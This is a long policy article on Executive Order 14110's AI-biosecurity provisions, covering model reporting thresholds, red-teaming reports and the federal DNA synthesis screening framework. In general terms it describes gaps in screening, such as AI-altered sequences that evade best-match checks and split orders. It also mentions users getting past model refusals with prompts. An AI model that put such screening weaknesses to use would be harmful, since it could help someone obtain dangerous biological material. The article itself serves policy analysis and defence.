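# Biden administration policy on AI and biosecurity: Executive Order 14110 and the DNA synthesis screening framework

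## Background: AI, synthetic DNA and the order of October 2023

*Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, was President Joe Biden's principal directive on artificial intelligence (AI). It gave federal departments many tasks, on subjects ranging from consumer fraud to cyber defence. A small part of it addressed the danger that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Under that part, companies building the most powerful AI models had to report on them to the government, and scientists with federal research money were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a new federal policy replaced the screening rules in November 2026.

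### How researchers buy synthetic DNA

DNA and RNA, the two nucleic acids, are chains of small chemical units (nucleotides) whose order carries genetic instructions. A biologist who needs a particular gene can isolate it from an organism or pay a company, called a provider, to build it chemically from a typed sequence. The customer needs only the sequence, not a sample of the original organism, and public databases hold the sequences of many pathogens.

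*Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), describes a typical order. The researcher designs a sequence and sends it to the provider. The provider, or a contractor, checks the sequence for anything dangerous and then checks who the researcher is. If neither check raises a concern, the provider makes the DNA and ships it. Otherwise, it refuses the order and may alert the authorities. But no law required either check, and the NSCEB staff noted many cases in which nobody screened at all.

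Drug companies, universities and contract research firms place most of these orders, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. They estimate that the United States accounts for roughly 30 to 40 percent of world purchases. A growing number of orders are for oligonucleotides, strands shorter than a gene, which a skilled worker can join into longer ones.

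A laboratory can also make DNA or RNA itself with a benchtop synthesizer. No outside company then sees the sequence unless the manufacturer has built a check into the machine. In April 2024 NSCEB cited a projection that within two to five years these machines would produce strands as long as the genomes of the smallest viruses.

Synthetic DNA is not a weapon when it arrives, and a sequence on a computer is still further from being one. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that handles screening guidance, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that DNA raises safety and security concerns only when someone engineers it to reconstitute an organism. Likewise, a virus or other biological agent designed by an AI model does no damage until somebody makes it in a laboratory, whereas a faked video can do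 damage as soon as a computer produces it. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies study commissioned by the order, drew this contrast and described the screening of DNA orders as an important checkpoint for anyone who uses a synthesis service.

Scientists have built viruses from their genetic sequences. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the policy debate to 2002, when three scientists at Stony Brook in New York assembled poliovirus from published sequence data and commercially available oligonucleotides (short strands of DNA). Their virus killed human cells in culture and paralysed or killed mice. In 2018 a Canadian team published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Many virologists had thought this infeasible because the horsepox genome is so large. People still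 disagree about how worrying these results are. Some specialists hold that buying the DNA is the easy part and that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can learn from a written protocol.

### Two worries about AI

Foundation models may lower that skill barrier. These are large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Four months before the order, Sandbrink (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that such models could supply information that past weapons programmes had struggled to find, and that they would become more useful to untrained people as they turned into laboratory assistants. The worry about these models is that more people could attempt an attack.

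Biological design tools raise a different worry, that an attack could be more severe. These models are trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genetic sequences, and help people who already have expertise. An analysis of the order by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. CSET warned that an expert might use such tools to design a new toxin, or to alter a known dangerous sequence just enough that a provider's screening software no longer recognises it. Sandbrink was most troubled by the prospect of combining the two kinds of model, which could make the worst agents both more harmful and more widely available.

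Both concerns appear in the order's text. It called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models" and defined them as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its first example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards meant to keep users from its dangerous abilities. The concern about design tools appears in a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and in the section on synthetic DNA, which cites AI's potential to increase misuse as a reason for acting.

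In April 2024 NSCEB staff thought that AI design tools probably could not yet design harmful sequences able to evade screening. The National Academies committee, reporting in 2025, judged that available tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins that might evade screening, though it expected the harm from a toxin to stay local. It found that the tools had only limited ability to model the traits that make an existing pathogen more virulent, and it found no tool that could design a virus from scratch. It saw little sign that AI was making the physical work easier. The committee left general chatbots out of its scope, so its relatively reassuring findings do not cover the help chatbots might give non-experts.

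Those findings describe the field in early 2025, and it has changed since. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes models that generate whole genes and longer stretches of genome. It also cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with nearly as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

### Voluntary screening, 2006 to 2023

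A few firms began screening DNA orders around the turn of the century, before AI became a concern. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* showed how patchy screening was by ordering a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome under an invented company name, for delivery to a house in London. That December the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended common screening standards and, as Epstein and colleagues recount, proposed tying federal research funding to the use of compliant suppliers. The government did not take up the funding idea for another 17 years. An interagency group that met from 2007 preferred voluntary guidelines, which officials could revise as the science changed and which needed no new regulator.

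Industry acted slightly before the government. In November 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to screen every gene order and every customer using a shared protocol. Their announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put the five firms' share of world gene synthesis capacity at about 80 percent. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* (Williams and Kane, 2023) gave the same rough figure for the IGSC's share of the industry 14 years later. The figure is probably best read as "most, but not all" of the industry.

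In October 2010 HHS published its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*. It recommended that providers check the sequence, verify the customer's identity, and look for warning signs, such as a request to mislabel the package or an offer to pay in cash. If any of these checks raised a concern, the provider was to ask what the DNA was for and could ask the FBI for advice.

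The sequence check used a method called "best match". Software compares the order with GenBank, a public database of known sequences, and finds the closest match. If that match belongs to a pathogen or toxin that federal law already controls, the order contains a sequence of concern and a person reviews it. Using only the closest match reduces false alarms, because dangerous and harmless microbes share many genes for basic cell functions. HHS wanted providers to be able to detect a dangerous stretch as short as 200 nucleotides, a length called the screening window, inside a longer order. The method misses harmful genes from organisms that are on no list, and it may miss new designs that resemble nothing in the database.

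HHS kept screening voluntary because, as ASPR explains, biologists did not understand the link between a sequence and disease well enough to write it into regulation, the technology was changing quickly, and American rules would have applied only to American providers. Most large providers were already screening. Over the following decade, the price of synthetic DNA fell while the cost of expert review did not, so screening took up a larger share of each sale. Williams and Kane pointed out that this rewarded firms that skipped it. By 2024, according to Mehta and Hopkins, the major providers commonly screened and smaller ones did so inconsistently.

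HHS updated its voluntary guidance on 13 October 2023, 17 days before the order. The *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) extended screening to RNA and to single strands. It kept the 200-nucleotide screening window but recommended cutting it to 50 within three years, and it urged providers to watch for customers who split a dangerous sequence across several small orders. It asked providers to treat any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity as a sequence of concern once that became practical, even if it came from an unregulated organism. It also recommended that manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers vet their buyers and build screening into the machines.

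### How the order divided the work

The order largely left the technical content of screening to this existing guidance. It added deadlines and some legal force, which varied widely by task. The dates in the table are counted from the day Biden signed the order.

| Task | Agency | Deadline | Whom it bound | Legal lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on powerful AI models and large computing clusters (section 4.2) | Department of Commerce | 90 days (28 January 2024) to impose the requirement | Companies developing, or intending to develop, dual-use foundation models; anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large computing cluster | Defense Production Act |
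| Studies of AI and biological risk (section 4.4(a)) | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for a report to the President; Department of Defense for a contract with the National Academies | 180 days (27 April 2024) for the report; 120 days (27 February 2024) to sign the contract | The departments themselves | The President's authority over the executive branch |
| Screening of synthetic DNA and RNA (section 4.4(b)) | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for a screening framework; agencies that fund life-sciences research for the funding condition | 180 days (27 April 2024) for the framework; 180 days after its release for the condition | Federally funded researchers, through the terms of their funding | Conditions on research funding |

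The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, gives the President powers over private industry for national defence. It allowed the White House to write that Commerce "shall require" companies to report, whether or not they took federal money. The reports were to cover training plans, the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Under Section 4.2, a developer whose tests found something alarming had to report it but did not have to delay, change or withhold the model.

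The order left any restriction on models for study. The DHS report had to include recommendations for regulating or overseeing how developers train, release and publish models that might pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Axios reported in *DHS* (2024) that the White House received the report in April 2024 and that the department published its findings that June. The National Academies study followed in 2025.

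The order took nearly the opposite approach to DNA. Screening is a restriction, since it exists so that providers can refuse sales, yet the order told OSTP only to "encourage" providers to adopt it. It did require funding agencies to make research money conditional on recipients buying from providers that follow the framework. A provider could show that it did so with an attestation, its own statement that it complies. CSET described the result as a new screening regulation for federally funded research. That description is fair for the researchers, but a provider that declined to take part faced no penalty under the order beyond losing those customers.

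Losing federally funded customers could hurt DNA providers. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of American buyers of double-stranded DNA, and argued that a purchasing rule would give providers a strong reason to comply. Mehta and Hopkins add that the incentive also applies to foreign providers that want to sell to American laboratories.

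The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with industry to develop technical specifications for screening, and DHS to design stress tests of the providers' systems. CSET noted that the framework was due within the same 180 days in which the consultation with industry was to begin, which left it unclear how the providers' advice would be incorporated.

A larger problem was that the funding condition did not bind buyers without federal funding. NSCEB staff expected screening to work best against unsophisticated people trying to buy dangerous material directly, since a capable state or group could make its own. A lone attacker of that sort is unlikely to hold a federal grant. The condition would affect such a person only if enough providers screened all orders to keep their federally funded customers, and even then the attacker could buy from a provider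 that did not screen. CSET concluded that closing this gap would require legislation making screening universal.

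## Reporting and testing of AI models

Officials wanted to receive the section 4.2 reports early, ideally before a company began training a model. They therefore needed a way to identify dangerous models before anyone could test them.

Executive Order 14110 defined a dual-use foundation model partly by how it was built and partly by its dangerous abilities. The model had to be large, learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting hidden parts of the data, without human labels), and be useful in a wide range of contexts. The order's examples of dangerous abilities were helping non-experts with weapons, automated hacking, and evading human control. Because nobody can confirm such abilities until a model exists, section 4.2 applied to companies that were developing "potential" dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to develop them.

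Counting models that had safeguards was sensible because users sometimes get around a model's refusals with prompts, and anyone who obtains the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

### What developers had to report

The company had to report its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to disclose who owned and held the model weights, share its red-teaming results, and describe any steps it had taken to improve those results.

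The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, the order required companies to report the results of specific kinds of tests. The first kind was whether a model lowered the barrier to "the development, acquisition, and use of biological weapons by non-state actors", meaning people or groups acting without a government. The others covered software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order's definition of a dangerous model also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but this interim list does not.

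The interim clause required companies to report the results of any such red-teaming they had conducted, but it did not require them to conduct any. A developer that had never tested its model for biological risks could comply with the clause without reporting any results.

### The two thresholds

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order determined who had to report by the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold was 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

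The protein model ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale introduced in 2024, shows the difference between the two thresholds. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' announcement, gives its training compute as more than 10^24 operations and its size as 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale's site also lists 10^24 operations, with training data from 2.78 billion natural proteins. ESM3 therefore used about ten times the biological threshold and about one hundredth of the general one, so a chatbot trained with the same compute would not have needed a report.

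The interim clause covered "any model" above the thresholds, so it seems to have included ESM3, even though a protein model arguably lacks the broad training data and wide range of uses that the order's definition requires. The lower threshold was presumably meant for models of this kind. According to Biohub, researchers used ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58 percent of its sequence with the nearest known one, after making and testing two batches of 96 candidates. The protein is harmless, but the experiment shows that such a model can propose working proteins very different from any found in nature.

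When the order appeared, few biological models were large enough to report. Epoch AI surveyed nearly a hundred of them in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* and singled out xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations. Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company built it, so an American reporting rule would probably not have reached them. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI found that training compute for biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, successors to those models would cross the threshold in about a year.

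Section 4.2 also required reports on large computing clusters, provisionally defined as those with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networking. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations and 17 minutes to perform 10^23. Training a biological model does not require a cluster that large. xTrimoPGLM-100B was trained for over five months on 768 chips whose combined capacity was less than 1 percent of the reporting threshold. The cluster rule was therefore of little use for finding developers of biological models.

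### The proposed Commerce rule

Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed turning this one-off survey into a standing duty. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, a company emails BIS if it is conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or plans to do so within six months.
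2. BIS replies with questions about training, weight security, red-teaming and other matters of safety or national security. The company has 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. It has seven days to answer any follow-up question.
4. A company with nothing new to report confirms this each quarter, and may stop after seven such quarters in a row.

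The proposed regulation omits the biological threshold. BIS wrote in the introduction to the proposal that it would cover models above 10^23 operations "in a separate survey", but gave no date. The rule as drafted would have left biological design tools almost entirely outside the order's model controls, and the developers of ESM3 would have had nothing to file. BIS still wanted the results of red-teaming on biological weapons, but only from developers of the largest general models.

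Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. In mid-November, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as not finalised. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The studies that the order commissioned

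The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found in its report that public AI tools could lower the barrier for people seeking to design, make and deliver chemical and biological weapons. Access to a laboratory remained an obstacle, but Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) describes the department's fear that an attacker might anonymously use a "cloud lab", which runs experiments for remote customers. Axios reported that DHS also noted high failure rates and confabulation, the confident invention of false information, in some chemical and biological models of the time.

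Most of the recommendations were for guidance and standards. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, DHS wanted a standard framework under which outside experts would test models before release and developers would report hazards afterwards. It proposed keeping some sensitive data, such as sequences linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease, out of public databases that AI could train on. It also suggested identity checks for customers of high-risk tools and finer-grained choices about releasing source code and weights. None of these proposals was enforceable. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office that wrote the report, thought the leading companies wanted to do a good job on safety but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

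The National Academies committee proposed monitoring data more closely than compute. A model cannot learn what makes a virus spread without the relevant measurements, so the appearance of a good dataset gives early warning of a new ability. The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which specific developments would trigger specific checks. For example, if researchers established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the government should test whether AI models could predict or design virulence. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials should assess the risk of its use in a weapon.

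Part of this second condition came about within months of the study's March 2025 release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a September 2025 preprint, *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria, not people, but *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports concern that similar methods might work on the genomes of smaller viruses with pandemic potential. The committee's finding that no tool could design a virus from scratch no longer holds for viruses in general, but the bacteriophage work does not show whether it still holds for viruses that infect humans.

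General chatbots have also improved since DHS described the failures of 2024. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined transcripts from a 2025 experiment in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from language models. The models had not made the novices noticeably more successful. The transcripts showed that the models of mid-2025 frequently gave bad advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, a different cause from the lack of tacit knowledge that many people would blame. By 2026 newer models were giving more accurate answers, so the experiment is weaker evidence about today's models than it first appears, though novices would still need manual skill and a laboratory.

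### Voluntary testing before release

While Commerce was drafting its rule, its US AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST after the order, began testing models. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. With its British counterpart, it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, including on biological tasks, and published the results in November and December respectively.

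These tests gave the government first-hand evidence, whereas under section 4.2 it relied on companies' accounts of their own results. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the institute had no power to hold back a release.

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued on 24 October 2024, built on the voluntary approach and put no new duty on developers. It made the institute the government's main contact with AI companies for safety testing and told it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, including for abilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons. It also called for a plan for classified tests of these abilities, because a thorough test of whether a model can help build a weapon may reveal how to build one. The order had already told the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether models produce biological, chemical or nuclear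 hazards.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the thresholds argued that training compute is a poor guide to biological danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that smaller models sometimes match or beat larger ones, and that biological tools need far less compute than general models. It adds that a developer could easily manipulate the "biological" label, which depends on the proportion of biological data in training. Epoch AI found that a model could avoid the label even without manipulation. A general model trained with 10^25 operations could take in all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences while its training data remained mostly text. It would meet neither threshold, yet might be as capable as a specialised model that had to report. Galactica-120B, a language model trained partly on biological databases with more than 10^23 operations, probably already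 fell outside both thresholds for this reason.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the order for using compute only to decide which models deserved reporting and closer scrutiny. A developer can estimate compute before training, when no test of dangerous abilities is possible. This is a good defence of the 10^26 threshold, which was meant for future models, and as of July 2024 nobody had officially reported a model above it. The defence works less well for biology, where a small model trained on the right data may be more worrying than a larger one. The National Academies' proposal to track datasets seems to suit biology better, although the committee meant it as a way to monitor the field, not as a legal trigger. Neither approach deals easily with the shift that *From capability uplift to capability governance* describes, from single design tools to systems that connect models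 with data and automated laboratories.

Some Republican politicians and industry groups objected that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, and that the White House went well beyond that purpose by using it to oversee AI software. BIS replied in the Federal Register that the act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. It argued that military equipment increasingly contains AI, so the government needed to know who was building powerful models and whether those models were reliable and secure.

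That argument is fairly strong for reports on training plans and cybersecurity, but weaker for reports on biological weapons. BIS reasoned that red-teaming results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counteract dangerous abilities, which is an indirect reason for asking whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make such a weapon. No court ruled on the argument while the order was in force.

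Critics complained about paperwork, but BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well resourced, and that their reports would take 5,000 hours a year altogether. That is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or two months of one employee's time. A leak could do much more harm than the paperwork, since the reports would gather the industry's most sensitive plans in one place. BIS promised confidentiality and asked for advice on how to store the reports. Had BIS extended the rule to biological models, the burden could also have fallen on academic laboratories, which develop many of those models, because its definition of a "company" expressly included universities.

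Others thought the rule required too little. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), submitted for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, recommended fuller quarterly reports on red-teaming and safety practices. It also recommended a confidential channel for employees to contact the government. This addresses a weakness of self-reporting, since the company decides how to describe its own results.

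The most basic objection to the reporting requirement is that section 4.2 let developers release a model regardless of its test results. Supporters could answer that officials need to know what models can do to design sensible restrictions, and that companies have a reason to test carefully if they must disclose the results. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on someone acting on the information.

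GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* recommends that governments regularly review the published evidence on what these tools can do, and use the results to decide on further tests and rules. In the meantime, it suggests mandatory screening of DNA orders, which could make dangerous material harder to buy whether or not the buyer has used AI.

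## The screening framework for synthetic DNA and RNA

GovAI's proposal would go further than the Biden administration did. OSTP (2024) issued the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 29 April 2024 under section 4.4(b) of the order, and the framework relied on research funding to get providers to participate.

### The six requirements

The 2024 framework applied to providers and to manufacturers, the companies that sell benchtop synthesizers. OSTP counted cloud labs, contract research organisations and university facilities that make DNA for other groups as providers too. To adhere, a company had to do six things:

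1. Attest that it follows the framework, either on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency.
2. Screen orders for sequences of concern.
3. Check that anyone who orders a sequence of concern, or a benchtop synthesizer, has a legitimate use for it.
4. Report suspicious orders to the authorities, usually the FBI.
5. Keep screening records for at least three years, including its reasons for accepting any customer whose order it had flagged.
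6. Protect its data, which include customers' identities and designs as well as any database of dangerous sequences.

OSTP took most of the framework's details from the October 2023 HHS guidance. The attestation was the main addition because it gave funding agencies a simple way to tell which companies their grantees could use.

At first, OSTP kept HHS's definition of a sequence of concern, which was a sequence that is a best match to a regulated agent, unless the same sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism or toxin. The match could be in the nucleotides or in the protein they encode. An agent counted as regulated if it was on the federal list of select agents and toxins, which people need permission to possess, or, for orders going abroad, on the Commerce Control List of goods that may need an export licence. OSTP planned to tighten these rules after two and a half years.

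| | From the start | From 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening window | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| Sequences of concern | Best matches to regulated agents | Also sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they come from |
| Comparison across orders | None required | Checks on whether short pieces ordered by one customer, together or over time, could form a sequence of concern |
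| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturer checks the buyer | Machine also screens each sequence before making it |

The screening window slides along the order. A gene of 1,200 nucleotides contains 1,001 overlapping windows of 200 nucleotides and 1,151 windows of 50, so the shorter window adds few comparisons. It lets the software detect much shorter dangerous stretches, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) points out that tighter settings also produce more false alarms.

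The wider definition of sequences of concern was less firm than it appears in the table. OSTP wrote in its definitions that these sequences "will include" those from unregulated organisms, but its instructions asked providers only to "make efforts to implement a mechanism" for finding them. A group of officials was to review the science before the second stage began. In May 2025, well before that stage was due to begin, President Trump told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

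### One order from start to finish

Suppose a university scientist is developing a diagnostic test and wants to use a federal grant to buy a gene of 1,200 nucleotides. She chooses a provider that has posted an attestation. On the order form, she gives her contact details and institution, and states whether she knows of any sequence of concern in the gene and whether she will use it herself or pass it on. The provider confirms her identity, for instance by checking that the delivery address belongs to the university.

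Software then compares each window of the gene with known sequences. One stretch matches a regulated agent more closely than it matches anything unregulated, so the software flags the order and a staff member takes over. If the software had flagged nothing, the provider would have made the DNA without further questions.

The staff member has to decide whether the scientist and her institution are legitimate. HHS suggests asking what the DNA is for and looking at evidence such as earlier publications, a grant number, the name of a biosafety officer or the institution's approval of the project. If the material is federally controlled, the provider may also need proof that the recipient has registered to hold it. The provider confirms that the university is a real legal entity with a reason to use synthetic DNA. It finds no problems, so it ships the gene and keeps a record of the order, the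 correspondence and its reasoning.

Suppose the customer's explanation does not match his job, and the biosafety officer he named has never heard of the project. The provider asks again, gets no convincing answer and refuses the order. It then contacts the FBI, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each of its 56 field offices. OSTP left each provider to write its own criteria for refusing orders, so two companies following the framework could reach different decisions about the same customer.

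### The funding condition and the September 2024 revisions

*Customers* (2024), a buyers' guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave 26 October 2024 as the start date for the funding condition. It listed the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy among the funders involved. An agency head could make an exception for an urgent health or security need after consulting OSTP and the FBI.

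A month before the rule was due to start, OSTP revised the framework and gave researchers and their institutions a grace period until April 2025. It also clarified that providers should check the identity of every customer but do the fuller check on legitimacy only for orders containing a sequence of concern.

The revised framework also let providers skip the legitimacy check for a list of "exempted sequences", which met the definition of a sequence of concern but had no known role in disease or toxicity. Epstein and colleagues regard this as a significant break with the HHS guidance of 2010 and 2023, which had covered every sequence unique to a regulated agent. They describe the revised framework as limited to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. OSTP's own summary describes a smaller change, in which providers could exempt these sequences but did not have to.

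OSTP also tightened the attestation. Someone with authority to speak for the company had to sign it, renew it by 1 January each year and promise to tell customers if the company stopped complying. A draft form from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set a 72-hour limit for that notice. CDC estimated that the form would take 20 minutes to complete. The signatory vouched for the company only "to the best of my knowledge". Companies could also write their own version. Twist Bioscience (2024), a large American provider, listed five practices in wording close to OSTP's.

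### Standards and stress tests

OSTP left it to NIST to specify how accurate screening had to be. NIST paid the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) to consult the industry, and during 2024 EBRC brought together 200 people from companies, universities, government and civil society.

EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) presented the two results, a draft guide to the information a provider should collect to support its attestation and a set of test sequences with known answers. NIST's first version of the test set labelled sequences according to the framework's definition, but the companies that write screening software had designed their tools to ignore harmless genes from regulated agents. The tools were therefore marked as missing many sequences that posed no danger.

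For the second version, NIST chose 500 sequences that were unique to regulated pathogens and had a documented role in disease, and 500 harmless ones, each 200 nucleotides long. All the participating software developers met the proposed pass marks:

- Recall, the share of dangerous sequences that the software flags, had to be at least 95 percent. The software could miss no more than 25 of the 500.
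- Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 sequences that it labels correctly, had to be at least 75 percent. Software that caught every dangerous sequence could therefore wrongly flag 250 harmless ones, half of the total, and still pass.

NIST deliberately treated a missed danger as worse than a false alarm. That makes sense for security, but each false alarm takes up a provider's staff time. EBRC also wanted providers to take the test, since they can change the settings of the software they buy, but the framework did not require them to pass it.

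NIST was more successful internationally. According to Epstein and colleagues, it led the American group working on a standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. The standard covers only double-stranded DNA, but it included screening at 50 base pairs two years before the framework's deadline for doing so.

DHS's stress tests were meant to produce recommended improvements every year. Epstein and colleagues found that when President Trump revoked the order, DHS had produced no methods for the tests and NIST had not completed its specifications and guides.

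EBRC's participants discussed a possible stress test in which a tester would place orders through the normal channels, which would test the provider's staff as well as its software. But the tester would see only the outcome. If the DNA arrived, the tester would not know whether the provider had failed to screen the order or had flagged it, looked into the customer and found no problem.

Starting in June 2025, NIST placed twelve orders containing viral sequences with various providers, according to its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Providers followed up on nine and processed three without questions. NIST could not conclude that those three were screening failures, partly because a provider may have recognised a federal laboratory as a legitimate customer.

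### Reception

Biosecurity groups mostly welcomed the framework but called for further measures. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gene Synthesis Screening* called it "a significant step forward" and urged Congress to extend it to all buyers. NSCEB's *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (June 2024) proposed baseline standards for every provider based in the United States or shipping there, with joint exercises to check that companies met them. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Epstein, Webster and colleagues, 2024) recommended a database for logging order information and a way to assess providers' compliance.

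The larger providers also supported the framework. In September 2024 the IGSC revised its protocol to fit it, but kept its stricter rule that members store sequence screening results for eight years. By 20 December, EBRC counted 12 attestations from providers in four countries on a public list run by Johns Hopkins. Mehta and Hopkins note that Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo, another biotechnology company, endorsed bills in line with the framework, and that it is fairly rare for an industry to ask for binding rules. One likely reason is that an attack using purchased DNA would damage every provider's business. Common standards would also help a company show that it had taken reasonable care.

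Researchers had more practical worries. The National Institutes of Health, the largest federal funder of life-sciences research, had told grantees that they could use its money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. EBRC still found it unclear how the rule applied to laboratories with mixed funding or to older grants, and what would happen to a scientist who broke it.

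The funding condition was meant partly to change how providers treat customers whom no institution oversees. Epstein and colleagues describe a school of thought that considers screening "largely performative" because institutions already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. This is a reasonable point about federally funded laboratories, but it doesn't apply to customers without such oversight.

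### Self-attestation without audit

Funding agencies relied on researchers to choose a suitable provider, and researchers relied on the provider's signed attestation, which nobody had to check. EBRC's participants heard that customers should not investigate attestations and would not be responsible for false ones. No federal agency had both the authority and the ability to verify a provider's screening, although the executive order had called for "verifiable" mechanisms.

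Some evidence suggested that screening practice varied. Epstein and colleagues cite interviews with 18 companies that found differences in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored it. They also cite a May 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA that could be used to rebuild a regulated virus. The IGSC called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories and its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. As with NIST's twelve orders, the outcome alone does not show whether the providers made a mistake.

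EBRC defended self-attestation as appropriate for the time being. An outside auditor would need access to confidential orders, and in 2024 there was no agreed test to apply. Those are good reasons to start with attestations, but they do not make attestations reliable. OSTP promised to explore independent audits, and *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for outside assessment of providers' screening.

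NIST has since supplied part of the missing evidence. In August 2025 it began a monthly test for providers, run through outside organisations. As of July 2026 the median provider result was 96.75 percent sensitivity (the same measure as recall), which is just above the pass mark and equivalent to missing six or seven of 200 dangerous sequences. But the median does not show how many providers fell below that mark, and a company with poor screening may be less likely to take the test. The test also does not measure how well staff judge customers.

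### Buyers without federal funding

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security estimated that the federal government funded 75 percent of life-sciences research as of late 2024, and called the rest a "25% risk gap". *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 percent of research on human pathogens takes place without federal money.

These figures are a good guide to the government's buying power but a poor measure of risk, since an attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant. The share of research also differs from the share of DNA sales, because drug companies are major buyers.

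IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80 percent of commercial providers would have to screen orders for screening to make a meaningful difference. OSTP's April text asked providers to take the six actions "for such procurement", meaning purchases with federal life-sciences money, so on a literal reading a company could attest that it adhered to the framework without screening its other orders. Few companies would probably want to run separate systems for the two kinds of order, and Twist Bioscience did not distinguish between them in its attestation.

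Other laws apply regardless of who pays. According to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, providers may not supply certain regulated or export-controlled sequences to people without authorisation, so they need at least enough screening to recognise those sequences. This narrows the gap for the most tightly controlled material but does not create a general duty to check customers.

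### The cost of screening

The funding condition offset the price advantage of providers that skip screening, because federally funded customers could buy only from companies that attested. It did not help screening providers that sold mainly to private buyers.
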